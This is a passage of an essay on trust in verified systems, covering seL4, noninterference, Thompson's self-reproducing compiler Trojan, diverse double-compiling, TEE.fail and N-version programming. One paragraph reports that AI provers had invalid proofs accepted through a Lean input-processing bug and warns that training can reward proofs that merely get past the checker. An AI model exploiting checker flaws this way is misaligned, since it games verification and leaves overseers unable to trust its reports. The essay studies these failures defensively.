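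*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof-solving, asserts that Lean also certified invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic. It concludes, correctly, that proof checkers only move the question of trust to the checker's own code. Moving it is still worthwhile because the checker is far smaller than the collection of proofs that depends on it, and people can recheck the old proofs after repairing it. seL4's main proofs use Isabelle, so none of these Lean bugs affects them. A separate small program can also check those proofs.

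Some failures come from the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in the part of Lean that processes user input. The bug affected versions before 4.20.0. The paper also warns about the Lean command native_decide, which accepts the result of running compiled code. A proof that uses it relies on the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of False. Lean's community has released a stricter checker, comparator, that refuses such commands and allows only a conservative set of axioms. The paper recommends the strictest available checks whenever developers reward a model for finding proofs, since training would otherwise reward proofs that merely get past the checker.

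A sound checker can still approve a proof of the wrong thing. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel checks only proofs, so a person has to confirm that the formal statement says what was meant. In *AI4SLT* (2026), AI wrote the statements too, and the resulting library of statistical learning theory contained three false ones that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve rises and falls. The AI agent kept leaving a gap in the proof and proposing ever larger rewrites, until a human showed with counterexamples that the statements were false.

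In that case the missing proof was at least a warning sign. When a security specification omits a requirement, there is no such sign, because a program can still satisfy the specification fully. AI could therefore shift much of the human effort from writing proofs to reading specifications, and short specifications are easier to read, just as short programs are.

### The objection from cost

The strongest practical objection is that most trusted code will never be formally verified because nobody can afford to do it. Landwehr had noted that verifying the Guard's trusted processes took far more resources than planned. Heiser estimates that a conventional kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as long, the square rule implies that the proof would take a million times as much work, or about 11 million person-years at seL4's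 original rate. This estimate is crude, but no plausible correction would make the project affordable.

Supporters of verification agree that nobody should try to verify an entire system. Heiser says that proving seL4 correct took no more effort than conventional high-assurance engineering, which provides no guarantees, but he also says that only a highly reusable component could justify that effort. Their plan is to verify the kernel once, use it in many products, and rely on it to isolate critical programs from unverified ones.

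The plan also calls for making the critical programs outside the kernel small. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, consists largely of separate components with fewer than 500 lines of code each. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser reports early signs that automatic tools can verify components of this size, and his group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. Users can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, but Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices because so much code would have to be trusted.

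Developers can sometimes verify existing code on a limited budget. At the 2026 summit, Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois described verifying an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. His team had little time or money, so they chose to verify an existing driver instead of writing a new one. They replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications, so their proof relies on those stand-ins being accurate.

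Proving more components correct doesn't by itself make a system reliable. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, argued in her keynote at the same summit that a system can still behave unpredictably even if every part behaves as proved. Rushby made a similar complaint about kernels and trusted processes. Small components make each proof easier, but they also leave more connections between components to specify and check.

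Companies also need a reason to pay for verification. The summit's panel on certification described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in better verification tools without a market, the market won't grow unless regulators require verification, and regulators won't require a technology they consider immature. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, has tried to break the deadlock through the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. An early draft of the supporting standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as the results of a tool that scans source code for memory errors. Andronick proposed adding proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as accepted ways to reduce risk. The drafters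 have accepted all three but have not yet finalised the text.

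## Writing a policy that has no exceptions

Some researchers took an exemption as a sign that the policy was wrong. If a print spooler can't do its job under the *-property, then that is the wrong rule for spoolers, and the designer should write one they can follow. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed an approach without trusted processes. They thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to admit programs that could use a system's resources without restriction. They wanted the designer to state precisely how each such program may interact with the rest of the system, and then to verify that the program complies.

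Goguen and Meseguer wanted a policy that fitted every program from the start. Williams's later advice to write constraints for each exempt program is similar, but it keeps a general rule and lists the exceptions.

### One rule for every component

Rushby had made a similar argument a year earlier. He reasoned that because a military kernel has to block every leak, including leaks through its own variables, it must both enforce a single system-wide policy and obey it. Any component whose job doesn't fit that policy then needs a privilege to bypass it. A system may have to follow one policy in its dealings with the outside world, but Rushby argued that the rules for its internal parts can't be a smaller version of that policy.

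His remedy starts from a system with no central kernel. Each user gets a private machine whose only connection is a line to a shared file server. A Trojan horse on a Secret user's machine can then communicate only with the file server. The file server runs one program and no user software, so it needs no operating system. If that program enforces the multilevel rules, nobody has to trust the users' machines.

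A shared printer gets its own machine too, with its own specification for headers and job separation. It also needs the file server to let it delete spool files at every level, which ordinary users can't do.

This privilege looks a lot like the old exemption from the *-property. Rushby expected sceptics to object that the components depend on each other and can't be studied separately. He replied that a kernelized system contains the same interactions, only less visibly. His reply is fair. The privilege is also narrower than the exemption, because the file server can offer the printer server a command that can only delete a finished spool file. The timing of deletions could still carry a signal, as with the spooler, so someone has to verify the printer server.

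### The encryption device

Rushby's best example is the device that encrypts traffic between a host computer and a network. The host's data must never reach the network unencrypted, but packet headers must, because the network needs them to deliver the packets. The device has four components:

- **Red** handles the protocols and message buffers on the host side.
- **The crypto** encrypts whatever red sends it and passes the result to black.
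- **Black** handles the network side.
- **The censor** sits on a second channel from red to black, the bypass, which carries headers without encrypting them.

When a packet arrives from the host, red sends the body to the crypto and the header to the censor. The censor checks that the header looks like a legitimate protocol exchange and passes it on. Black puts the two parts together and transmits the packet.

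Rushby considered red's software too large and complex to verify, so the design has to work even if red is hostile. Red can send data only to the crypto, which encrypts it, or over the bypass, where it has to look like a header.

A hostile red can still hide data in valid headers. If each header has a field with 16 legitimate values and the censor can't check which is correct, red can encode 4 bits in each header. At 100 packets a second, it could leak a 256-bit key in under a second. A stricter censor might pass only one header a second and let red choose between only two values. At the resulting 1 bit a second, leaking a page of 2,000 characters (16,000 bits) would take about four and a half hours. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the leak to an acceptable level. The organisation has to decide what level is acceptable, and even 1 bit a second may be too much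 if red can leak a short key.

| Part | Possible result of a failure | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Hides data in headers, at the rate the censor allows | No, if that rate is acceptable |
| Black | Exposes headers and encrypted text, which go onto the network anyway | No |
| Crypto | Sends data out unencrypted | Yes |
| Censor | Lets data through the bypass | Yes |
| Separation of the parts | Gives red another route to black | Yes |

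The censor is the only software in the table that makes a security decision, and it is small. Neither the censor nor the crypto needs an exemption from the policy, because the policy is the diagram of permitted channels.

### A kernel that only separates

Four boxes joined by wires would be secure but expensive, so Rushby proposed running all the components on one processor under what he called a separation kernel. The kernel's only function would be to give each component an environment indistinguishable from a machine of its own, with the same channels the wires would have provided. It contains no security policy, and trusted components such as the censor need no special privileges from it. Much later, seL4 also left the policy to the designer.

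The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, already had such a kernel running on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The Secure User Environment (SUE) occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It could be this small because it left so much out:

- Each component had a fixed area of memory.
- The kernel did no scheduling. A component ran until it chose to give up its turn.
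- Each device belonged permanently to one component, which controlled it directly. The kernel only passed on its interrupts.
- No device could access memory directly, since such access would bypass the memory protection. The designers used special hardware to recover the lost speed.

The seL4 proofs have to assume that devices with direct memory access behave properly, but SUE avoided that assumption by banning such devices. The ban was practical for a system with one fixed function and would be much harder to impose on a general-purpose computer.

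To prove that such a kernel isolates two components, Rushby defined a view for each one. Let red(X) be the part of machine state X that red can perceive, and black(X) the part that black can perceive. If the kernel performs an operation for red that takes the machine from state X to state Y, two conditions must hold:

1. red(Y) is the state that a private machine belonging to red would reach by performing the corresponding operation from red(X).
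2. black(Y) = black(X).

Four more conditions cover devices, outputs and the choice of the next operation.

This method handles the switch between programs, which information flow analysis had wrongly rejected. Black's view includes its own register values, wherever the kernel keeps them. The switch moves those values without changing them, so black(Y) = black(X) and the second condition holds.

Isolation is too strict for the encryption device, whose components have to communicate. A channel in software is an object that one component writes and another reads. Rushby proposed "cutting" each permitted channel by replacing this object with two unconnected ones, then proving that the components were isolated, which would show that no other channel existed. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), Rushby reported that other researchers had found this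 argument subtly flawed, although the method for proving complete isolation needed only minor corrections.

The proof of isolation also ignores timing. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) collapsed repeated values before comparing the outputs that a user sees, so 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 counts as the same as 1, 2, 3. A component that slows another down can therefore send it signals without violating the definition of isolation. The definition also allows one component to halt the machine. Rushby deliberately left both problems out because he thought a simple kernel could not solve them.

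Separation can't remove the need to trust components that serve several levels. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, compared a computer to an office where clerks fetch folders from vaults. A guard lets a Secret clerk take folders from the Unclassified vault, since this is reading down. Suppose the vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and its own filing clerk keeps a record of where everything is. If a Secret clerk asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest, the filing clerk can convert the numbers to letters and get the word ENIGMA. He can then write it in a new folder and give it to the next Unclassified visitor.

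The guard has followed his rules, but the filing clerk is the problem because he serves visitors from several levels and remembers what they asked for. Rushby concluded that components like the clerk generally need to be trusted, and he counted their trusted parts in the trusted computing base along with the separation mechanism. Each component is easier to specify because its job is narrow, but a system with many shared services will have many of them.

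### Noninterference

A policy without exceptions also needs a definition of security that doesn't depend on a particular mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer supplied one, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They modelled a computer as a machine that receives a sequence of commands, each from a known user, and shows every user some output. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after it. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

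out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*), *u*).

A system is multilevel secure if users at or above any given level do not interfere with users at any lower level.

Suppose a shared disk has 100 free blocks. An Unclassified clerk creates a one-block file, a major creates a one-block Secret file, and the clerk then checks how much space is left. The clerk sees 98 free blocks but would see 99 if the major's command were deleted, so the system fails the noninterference test. The Bell-LaPadula rules might not prevent this leak, because the count of free blocks may not be an object with a security level.

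Nobody can test every sequence of commands, but a later result by Goguen and Meseguer, the unwinding theorem, reduces the problem to single commands. For each user, the designer identifies which machine states look the same to that user, then proves three things:

- States that look the same to a user give that user the same output.
- If two states look the same to a user, they still do after the same command runs in both.
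- A command from someone who must not interfere with a user leaves the state looking the same to that user.

A downgrader fails the noninterference test however careful it is. Suppose a Secret user writes a report, the downgrader releases one approved paragraph, and an Unclassified user reads it. Without the Secret user's command, the downgrader would have nothing to release, so the Unclassified user would see something different.

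The encryption device fails for the same reason. If red sends nothing, no encrypted packet appears on the network. The strength of the cipher makes no difference, because the definition counts any visible change, even one nobody can decipher. Dropping the requirement would be just as bad, since the policy would then let red send plain text directly to black.

A result that Rushby later proved explains why such components kept needing exemptions. A designer can express a policy by giving each component a security level if and only if the policy is transitive, meaning that whenever A may affect B and B may affect C, A may also affect C. "Secret may affect Unclassified, but only through the downgrader" is not transitive, so no assignment of levels can express it. A system that only compares levels therefore has to make its downgrader an exception.

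### Allowing a flow only through a named component

Goguen and Meseguer thought their definition could handle policies of this kind, but their method was incorrect, as Rushby recounts, and they revised it in a second paper. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment, in the mid-1980s. Haigh and Young observed that the test should delete a Secret user's command only if the downgrader does nothing afterward that could pass on the command's effects.

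Rushby's version works backwards through the commands. It starts with a set containing only the observer. If the component that issued a command may directly affect some member of the set, the command stays and its component joins the set. Otherwise the test deletes the command. The system is secure if the observer sees the same output before and after the deletions.

Suppose the policy lets Secret affect the downgrader and the downgrader affect Unclassified, but doesn't let Secret affect Unclassified directly. The Secret user writes a report, the downgrader releases a paragraph, and the Secret user then adds a name. The observer is an Unclassified user:

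| Command, latest first | May it directly affect the set? | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret user adds a name | No | Delete | Unclassified |
| Downgrader releases a paragraph | Yes, Unclassified | Keep | Unclassified, downgrader |
| Secret user writes the report | Yes, the downgrader | Keep | Unclassified, downgrader, Secret |

The Unclassified user must see the same thing whether or not the Secret user added the name. The original report may affect what the Unclassified user sees, because the downgrader acted after it. Under a similar policy, red may affect black only if the crypto or the bypass acts in between. The downgrader and the crypto are part of the policy, and no component is exempt from it.

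Getting the mathematics right took several attempts. There were errors in Goguen and Meseguer's first method and in Rushby's own argument about cutting channels. Rushby also argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was incorrect, and he had a proof-checking program verify his replacement. Experts made these mistakes on systems with three or four components, so a designer who writes a new policy for each system should expect to make some too. But researchers could find the errors because the definitions were explicit, whereas an informal argument that a trusted process is safe is harder to check.

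### Policies for particular applications

Other researchers wrote policies in terms of the work a system does. In 1984, Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean published a security model for military message systems. It grew out of research on prototype secure systems and a military trial of email over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They specified security for the application users work with, not for the operating system underneath.

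The message-system model makes downgrading an ordinary operation with its own conditions. Only a user in the role of downgrader may lower a classification, and only by explicitly asking to do so. Another rule restricts who may release a draft message. This answers much of Landwehr's earlier complaint that the Bell-LaPadula model could handle routine office work only through trusted processes. The drawback is the effort of proving a new policy for every application, since a model for messages is little use for a database. Heiser's argument that only a highly reusable component justifies the effort of verification counts against this approach.

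Type enforcement, which Boebert and Kain proposed in 1985, uses a more general mechanism. The designer assigns each program to a domain and each file to a type, and a table lists which domains may read or write which types. To ensure that nobody prints a document without a classification label, the table might look like this:

| Domain | Unlabelled documents | Labelled documents |
|---|---|---|
| User's programs | Read and write | None |
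| Labeller | Read | Write |
| Printer software | None | Read |

A user's program can reach the printer only through the labeller. Boebert and Kain called this arrangement an assured pipeline, and information-flow rules for AI agents now use a similar idea. The labeller needs no exemption, because the table gives it exactly the access its job requires. But a labeller that stamped "Unclassified" on every document would still comply with the table.

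### System Z

A system can follow a policy without exception and still protect nothing if the policy is badly written. McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* demonstrates this with an imaginary system called System Z, which begins in a secure state and has only one operation. When a program requests any type of access to any file, System Z lowers every program and file to the lowest security level, adds the permission to the access matrix, and grants the request.

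From then on nobody can read up or write down, because everything is at the same level. Every state of System Z meets the Bell-LaPadula definition of security, yet anyone can read anything. McLean assumed for simplicity that the system had no trusted subjects, so exemptions did not cause the failure.

Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if no operation adds a forbidden access or leaves one in place. Some people took this "Basic Security Theorem" as a reason for confidence in their model. But McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, proved the same theorem for a reversed *-property that lets programs copy secrets into unclassified files. The theorem holds for almost any definition of a secure state, so it can't show that a definition is good.

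In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, Bell replied that McLean had confused the model's definition of security with his own intuitions. The model covered three properties and was never presented as covering everything people mean by security. Designers who don't want System Z's operation can add a tranquility rule. The strong form forbids any change to a file's level, and the weak form allows a change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks for one.

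Bell also described a system that would need the operation. Military observers carry a computer close to enemy lines, and it must destroy its secrets if capture is imminent. It overwrites all its files and then regrades them as Unclassified. The model doesn't represent the overwriting, so it shows only a mass downgrade like System Z's. Bell said that many accredited systems had such a function.

The example supports Bell's claim that a mass downgrade isn't always a breach. But it also supports McLean's practical point, because the observers' computer and System Z look alike in the model, though only the first protects its secrets. A buyer who knows only that a product conforms to the model can't tell which kind it is. McLean noted that the Orange Book had nevertheless described the *-property as sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information.

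McLean tried to write a better definition by restricting the operations as well as the states. He admitted it was still too lax, because it allowed the system to lower a file's level whenever nobody had the file open. He suggested that there may be several concepts of security with only a family resemblance, and that researchers should define the relevant one for each application.

### Where information may go, and what may go there

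Intransitive noninterference fixes the route that information must take, but it allows a great deal to pass along it. In the report example, once the downgrader has acted, everything the Secret user did beforehand may affect what the Unclassified user sees. A downgrader that released the whole report would pass the test, as would one that released only the approved paragraph. Likewise, a "crypto" that passed text through unchanged would satisfy the encryption device's diagram. Rushby acknowledged the gap in a footnote: "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do."

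The difficulty of that problem depends on the component. A designer can specify a cipher exactly, by giving the output it must produce for each message and key, and then prove that the code matches. A censor's specification can be just as exact about which headers to accept, but it can't exclude a secret encoded in a valid header. A designer can prove that a labeller copies the label from a file's record, but the label will be right only if someone entered it correctly.

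The Guard is the hardest case, because a correct release depends on what a message means and what the recipient already knows. Goguen and Meseguer excluded this problem from their approach, including cases where harmless items reveal a secret when combined. They also described verification as the last of four steps, and the only purely mathematical one, after finding out what security a community needs, stating those needs formally, and modelling the system. For a Guard built on a separation kernel, one could prove that the system shows the officer every downward message and sends exactly what the officer approved. But nobody has specified which messages the officer should approve, so the system still relies on the officer's judgement.

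## Trust in compilers, hardware and independent checks

Even seL4's proofs assume that the processor works as specified. Verification moves trust to the underlying tools and machines, and at some level these must be trusted without proof.

One response is to spread trust over several parts that are unlikely to fail together, so that no single flaw or attacker can break the policy unnoticed. How well this works depends on how independently the parts fail.

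### A flaw that appears in no source code

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary that the machine runs. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so an existing binary compiles the source of the next version. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explored what this means for security, starting with a harmless example. C programs represent some special characters by codes, such as \n for a new line. To add the code \v for a vertical tab, a programmer has to put the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new binary already translates \v to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each binary passes it on to the next.

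A Trojan horse can survive in a compiler's binary after it has been deleted from the source. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One detects the source of the Unix login program and makes the compiled program accept an extra password. The other detects the compiler's own source and puts both additions into the new binary. An attacker who installs this binary can then delete the additions from the source. People can read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, and recompiling the compiler doesn't remove the additions, because the infected binary does the recompiling.

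Thompson said he had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early time-sharing system, but could not identify the document. It was Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics. They noticed that the compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in it could maintain itself when the compiler was recompiled. They thought such trap doors were more complex than other kinds but "quite practical to implement".

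Thompson did try the attack. David Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson subverted another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes that cites forum posts, someone in the other department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. They debugged it and rebuilt it from assembly code, which removed the Trojan horse without their realising what it was. Both accounts are second-hand. The account in *Trusting Trust* is at least plausible, since hidden code can have bugs too, and Wheeler remarks that programmers may mistake a malfunctioning Trojan horse for an ordinary compiler defect.

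Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The compiler was only an example. He could also have picked an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and he expected flaws to be harder to find at each lower level. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Thompson ended by criticising the press for making heroes of young hackers, and wanted breaking into a computer to carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house.

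Nobody can create a whole computer alone, so Thompson's rule is impossible to follow. His other advice, to trust the people who wrote the software, is more practical and resembles the military's reliance on clearances. But a user rarely knows who worked on a compiler, and Wheeler points out that an attacker could bribe one of its developers or break into their network. Thompson offered no way to tell whether a particular binary was infected.

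### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer had posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details and tried it. Suppose a user has a compiler binary, A, source code that is supposed to be A's, and a different compiler, T.

1. Compile the source with A. If the result isn't identical to A, the user doesn't yet know exactly how A was built and has to find out before going on.
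2. Compile the source with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile the same source again with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A match at step 1 doesn't show that A is clean, because an infected compiler also reproduces itself. B will look nothing like A, since two compilers almost never translate a program into the same bytes. But if the source is A's source, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. A produces A from this source, so B should too, and C should equal A. If A contains hidden code, C will lack it and the comparison will fail. A doesn't run in steps 2 and 3, so it can't interfere with them.

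The second compiler may have faults of its own, provided that they are not the same as A's:

| State of compiler T | Result if A is clean | Result if A is infected |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | Match | Mismatch |
| Hidden code that ignores A's source | Match | Mismatch |
| A bug that affects how it compiles A's source | Usually a mismatch, which is a false alarm | Mismatch |
| The same hidden code as A, with the same trigger | Mismatch | Match, so the attack goes unnoticed |

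Wheeler calls T "trusted", meaning there is justified confidence that it has no hidden code that would affect this test. That is closer to "trustworthy", but only for one narrow task. T can still be slow, produce poor code or contain a Trojan horse aimed at some other program.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The machine that runs the test, the program that compares the files and the means of obtaining A and its source must also be free of hidden code that would affect the result.
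- T must give every construct in the source the meaning that the source relies on.
- Compiler options, libraries and anything else that affects the output must be the same in steps 1 and 3.
- The compiler must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. For his first demonstration, Wheeler checked the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files didn't match, and after much effort he traced the difference to two innocent bugs in tcc. It mishandled one kind of number conversion, so it sometimes used a longer form of an instruction than it needed. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without clearing the other two bytes. After he patched both bugs, the files were identical. A mismatch therefore calls for investigation but doesn't prove there was an attack.

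The 2005 method covered only compilers that had compiled themselves. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) extended it to compilers built by a different parent compiler, such as an older version. In the extended method, step 2 uses the parent's source and step 3 uses the source of the compiler under test. The dissertation includes a formal proof that, if the files match and the assumptions hold, the binary corresponds to its source. It also demonstrates the method on GCC and on a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

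Wheeler explains why someone with a trustworthy second compiler, T, would not simply use it for everything. T may be too slow or too limited for daily work. More importantly, if people relied on T alone, an attacker who corrupted it would control everything built with it. When T is a separate check, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and repeating the test with other compilers increases the number they have to corrupt.

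Ideally, no version of A has ever compiled T, because A could have planted hidden code in it. A compiler written long before A is unlikely to contain a trigger for A, but Wheeler warns against downloading an old copy without checking it, since someone may have altered it recently. Using a different processor and operating system protects against hidden code in the machine that runs the test. Wheeler compares the resulting evidence to a legal proof, which gets stronger as independent evidence accumulates.

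A match shows only that nothing is hidden from someone who reads the source. The source itself may still contain a Trojan horse. An attacker could also add self-perpetuating code to the source of one release and remove it from the next, which the infected release would then compile. Comparing only the first and last versions of the source would miss this, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

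### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Few users will compile a compiler twice to check it. Wheeler suggested that organisations could run this check for them and publish fingerprints of the binaries that passed. The reproducible builds movement applies a similar idea to ordinary software. Developers remove whatever makes two builds of the same source differ, such as timestamps, so that anyone can rebuild a program and compare the result with the published binary. If an attacker has tampered with the publisher's build server, the two binaries won't match.

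Linux distributions have done much of the work on reproducible builds. Debian 13, released in August 2025, includes a tool that shows users which of their installed packages others have reproduced. That year, Fedora's developers proposed raising the share of its packages that are reproducible from about 90% to at least 99%.

Reproducible builds alone don't rule out Thompson's attack, because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same infected compiler will get the same infected binary. Bootstrappable builds address this by starting from less ready-made binary code. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another distribution, built their packages from a seed program of 357 bytes, which a person can check by hand. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to GCC. The process still needed an existing operating-system kernel and a ready-made interpreter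 of about 25 megabytes to run the build steps, so users had to trust those binaries too.

### Hardware

All these builds run on processors that nobody has rebuilt from source. Wheeler's method can check microcode and hardware designs because they are data, but applying it to a chip would require a way to show that two physical chips are the same.

A computer also contains many small processors that its owner seldom thinks about. Steven Bellovin wrote *What Must We Trust?* (2015) after Kaspersky researchers found malware hidden in the firmware (built-in software) of disk drives. Others had demonstrated attacks on the processors inside batteries, webcams and USB devices. The Orange Book's trusted computing base should in principle include all such parts, but Bellovin thought the term had come to mean whatever we have to trust, "even if we don't know what it is". He also complained that compilers,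 which had always belonged in the base, were far too large to be trustworthy; GCC's manual page alone ran to about 90,000 words.

Processor makers have tried to reduce what users must trust by offering protected execution. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software is running. A customer who rents a computer in a data centre can check the signature remotely before sending secrets. The customer no longer has to trust the host's operating system, but has to rely on the chip and on the secrecy of its signing keys.

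In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looked the same, and the researchers could use the repetitions to recover secret keys. Some of these keys signed attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one.

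The TEE.fail attack requires physical access, and Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against someone who tampers with the memory connection. Their processors' protection may still be worth having for a company worried about hackers on the internet, but it is much weaker against the data centre's own staff, who can open the machine. Adding a second processor from another maker would help only if the same equipment didn't defeat both, and TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD.

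### Programs written independently

Engineers had hoped to get reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately. In N-version programming, N such programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The gain is large if the programs fail independently. For example, if each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs, at least two fail on the same run with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is 0.001, or about 3 times in a million.

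John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that people who work separately make independent mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their output with that of an extensively tested 28th program.

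Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such tests, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Failures also coincided across the two universities. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on the same 323. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common, since the Irvine program failed on fewer than one test in 1,000.

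Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

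On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a voting group of three failed about 40 times, so they did not conclude that voting is useless. But the individual failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed only about once.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the study. Knight and Leveson answered them about five years after first presenting the results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to the reply, Avizienis had dismissed the work as the product of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also thought that the program was too small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that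 a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults.

They cited their own experiment, in which teams of two wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Before acceptance, the teams removed 82 faults, only two of which were identical. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Voting depends on programs not failing on the same input, and in their own experiment quite different faults had often made programs fail together. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed so many of the algorithms that the six programs had nearly the same design. The 200 tests, they said, were only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their programs themselves.

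The reply is convincing about identical faults but weaker on whether better methods would help. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been adequate for software on which lives depend, and said only that nobody had shown that stricter procedures reduce coincident failures. Both experiments used students and programs far smaller than a large industrial system.

A later NASA study is stronger evidence than either side's arguments. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991) tested 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the developers had used a method close to UCLA's, and the results again contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. The study's co-authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. Voting helped here too,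 reducing the average failure rate from about 6,000 per million for one program to 200 for a group of three.

The disagreement matters for aircraft because US regulators require failures of the most critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testers can't wait to see how often two versions fail together. An engineer who multiplies small failure rates to reach the target is relying on an assumption of independence that nobody can check.

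### What coincident failures mean for compiler checks

Wheeler's method also compares the work of independently written programs, but he gives two reasons why the same doubt mostly doesn't apply to it. First, Knight and Leveson needed their programs to agree on a million different inputs, while his test uses only the source code of one compiler and its parent. Second, he is looking for code deliberately designed to recognise a compiler and reproduce itself inside it, and two programmers won't both write that by accident the way they might both forget about 180 degrees. He accepts that two compilers could share an ordinary bug that makes them mistranslate the source identically, and that his test would then miss it.

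This is a good answer for accidents. But the failure rates of honest programmers don't apply to an attacker who can reach both compilers and make them fail together on purpose. The strength of the check then depends on who had access to each compiler and where its binaries came from, which a defender can investigate but can't calculate.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. But cheaper versions are not necessarily independent, because AI models can make correlated errors. Anyone who relies on a vote among their programs needs to measure how often those programs fail together.

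## Whether a trained model can be verified

The case for trusting seL4 rests on a written specification, readable source code and a chain of proofs down to the machine code. A large language model (LLM), which a developer trains on huge amounts of text to generate text, has no equivalent of these. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts a little at a time.

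The specification is the hardest part to supply. A designer can state exactly when a kernel may let a program change a page of memory, but nobody knows how to define honest medical advice, or code without a deliberate flaw, as precisely for every prompt a user might type.

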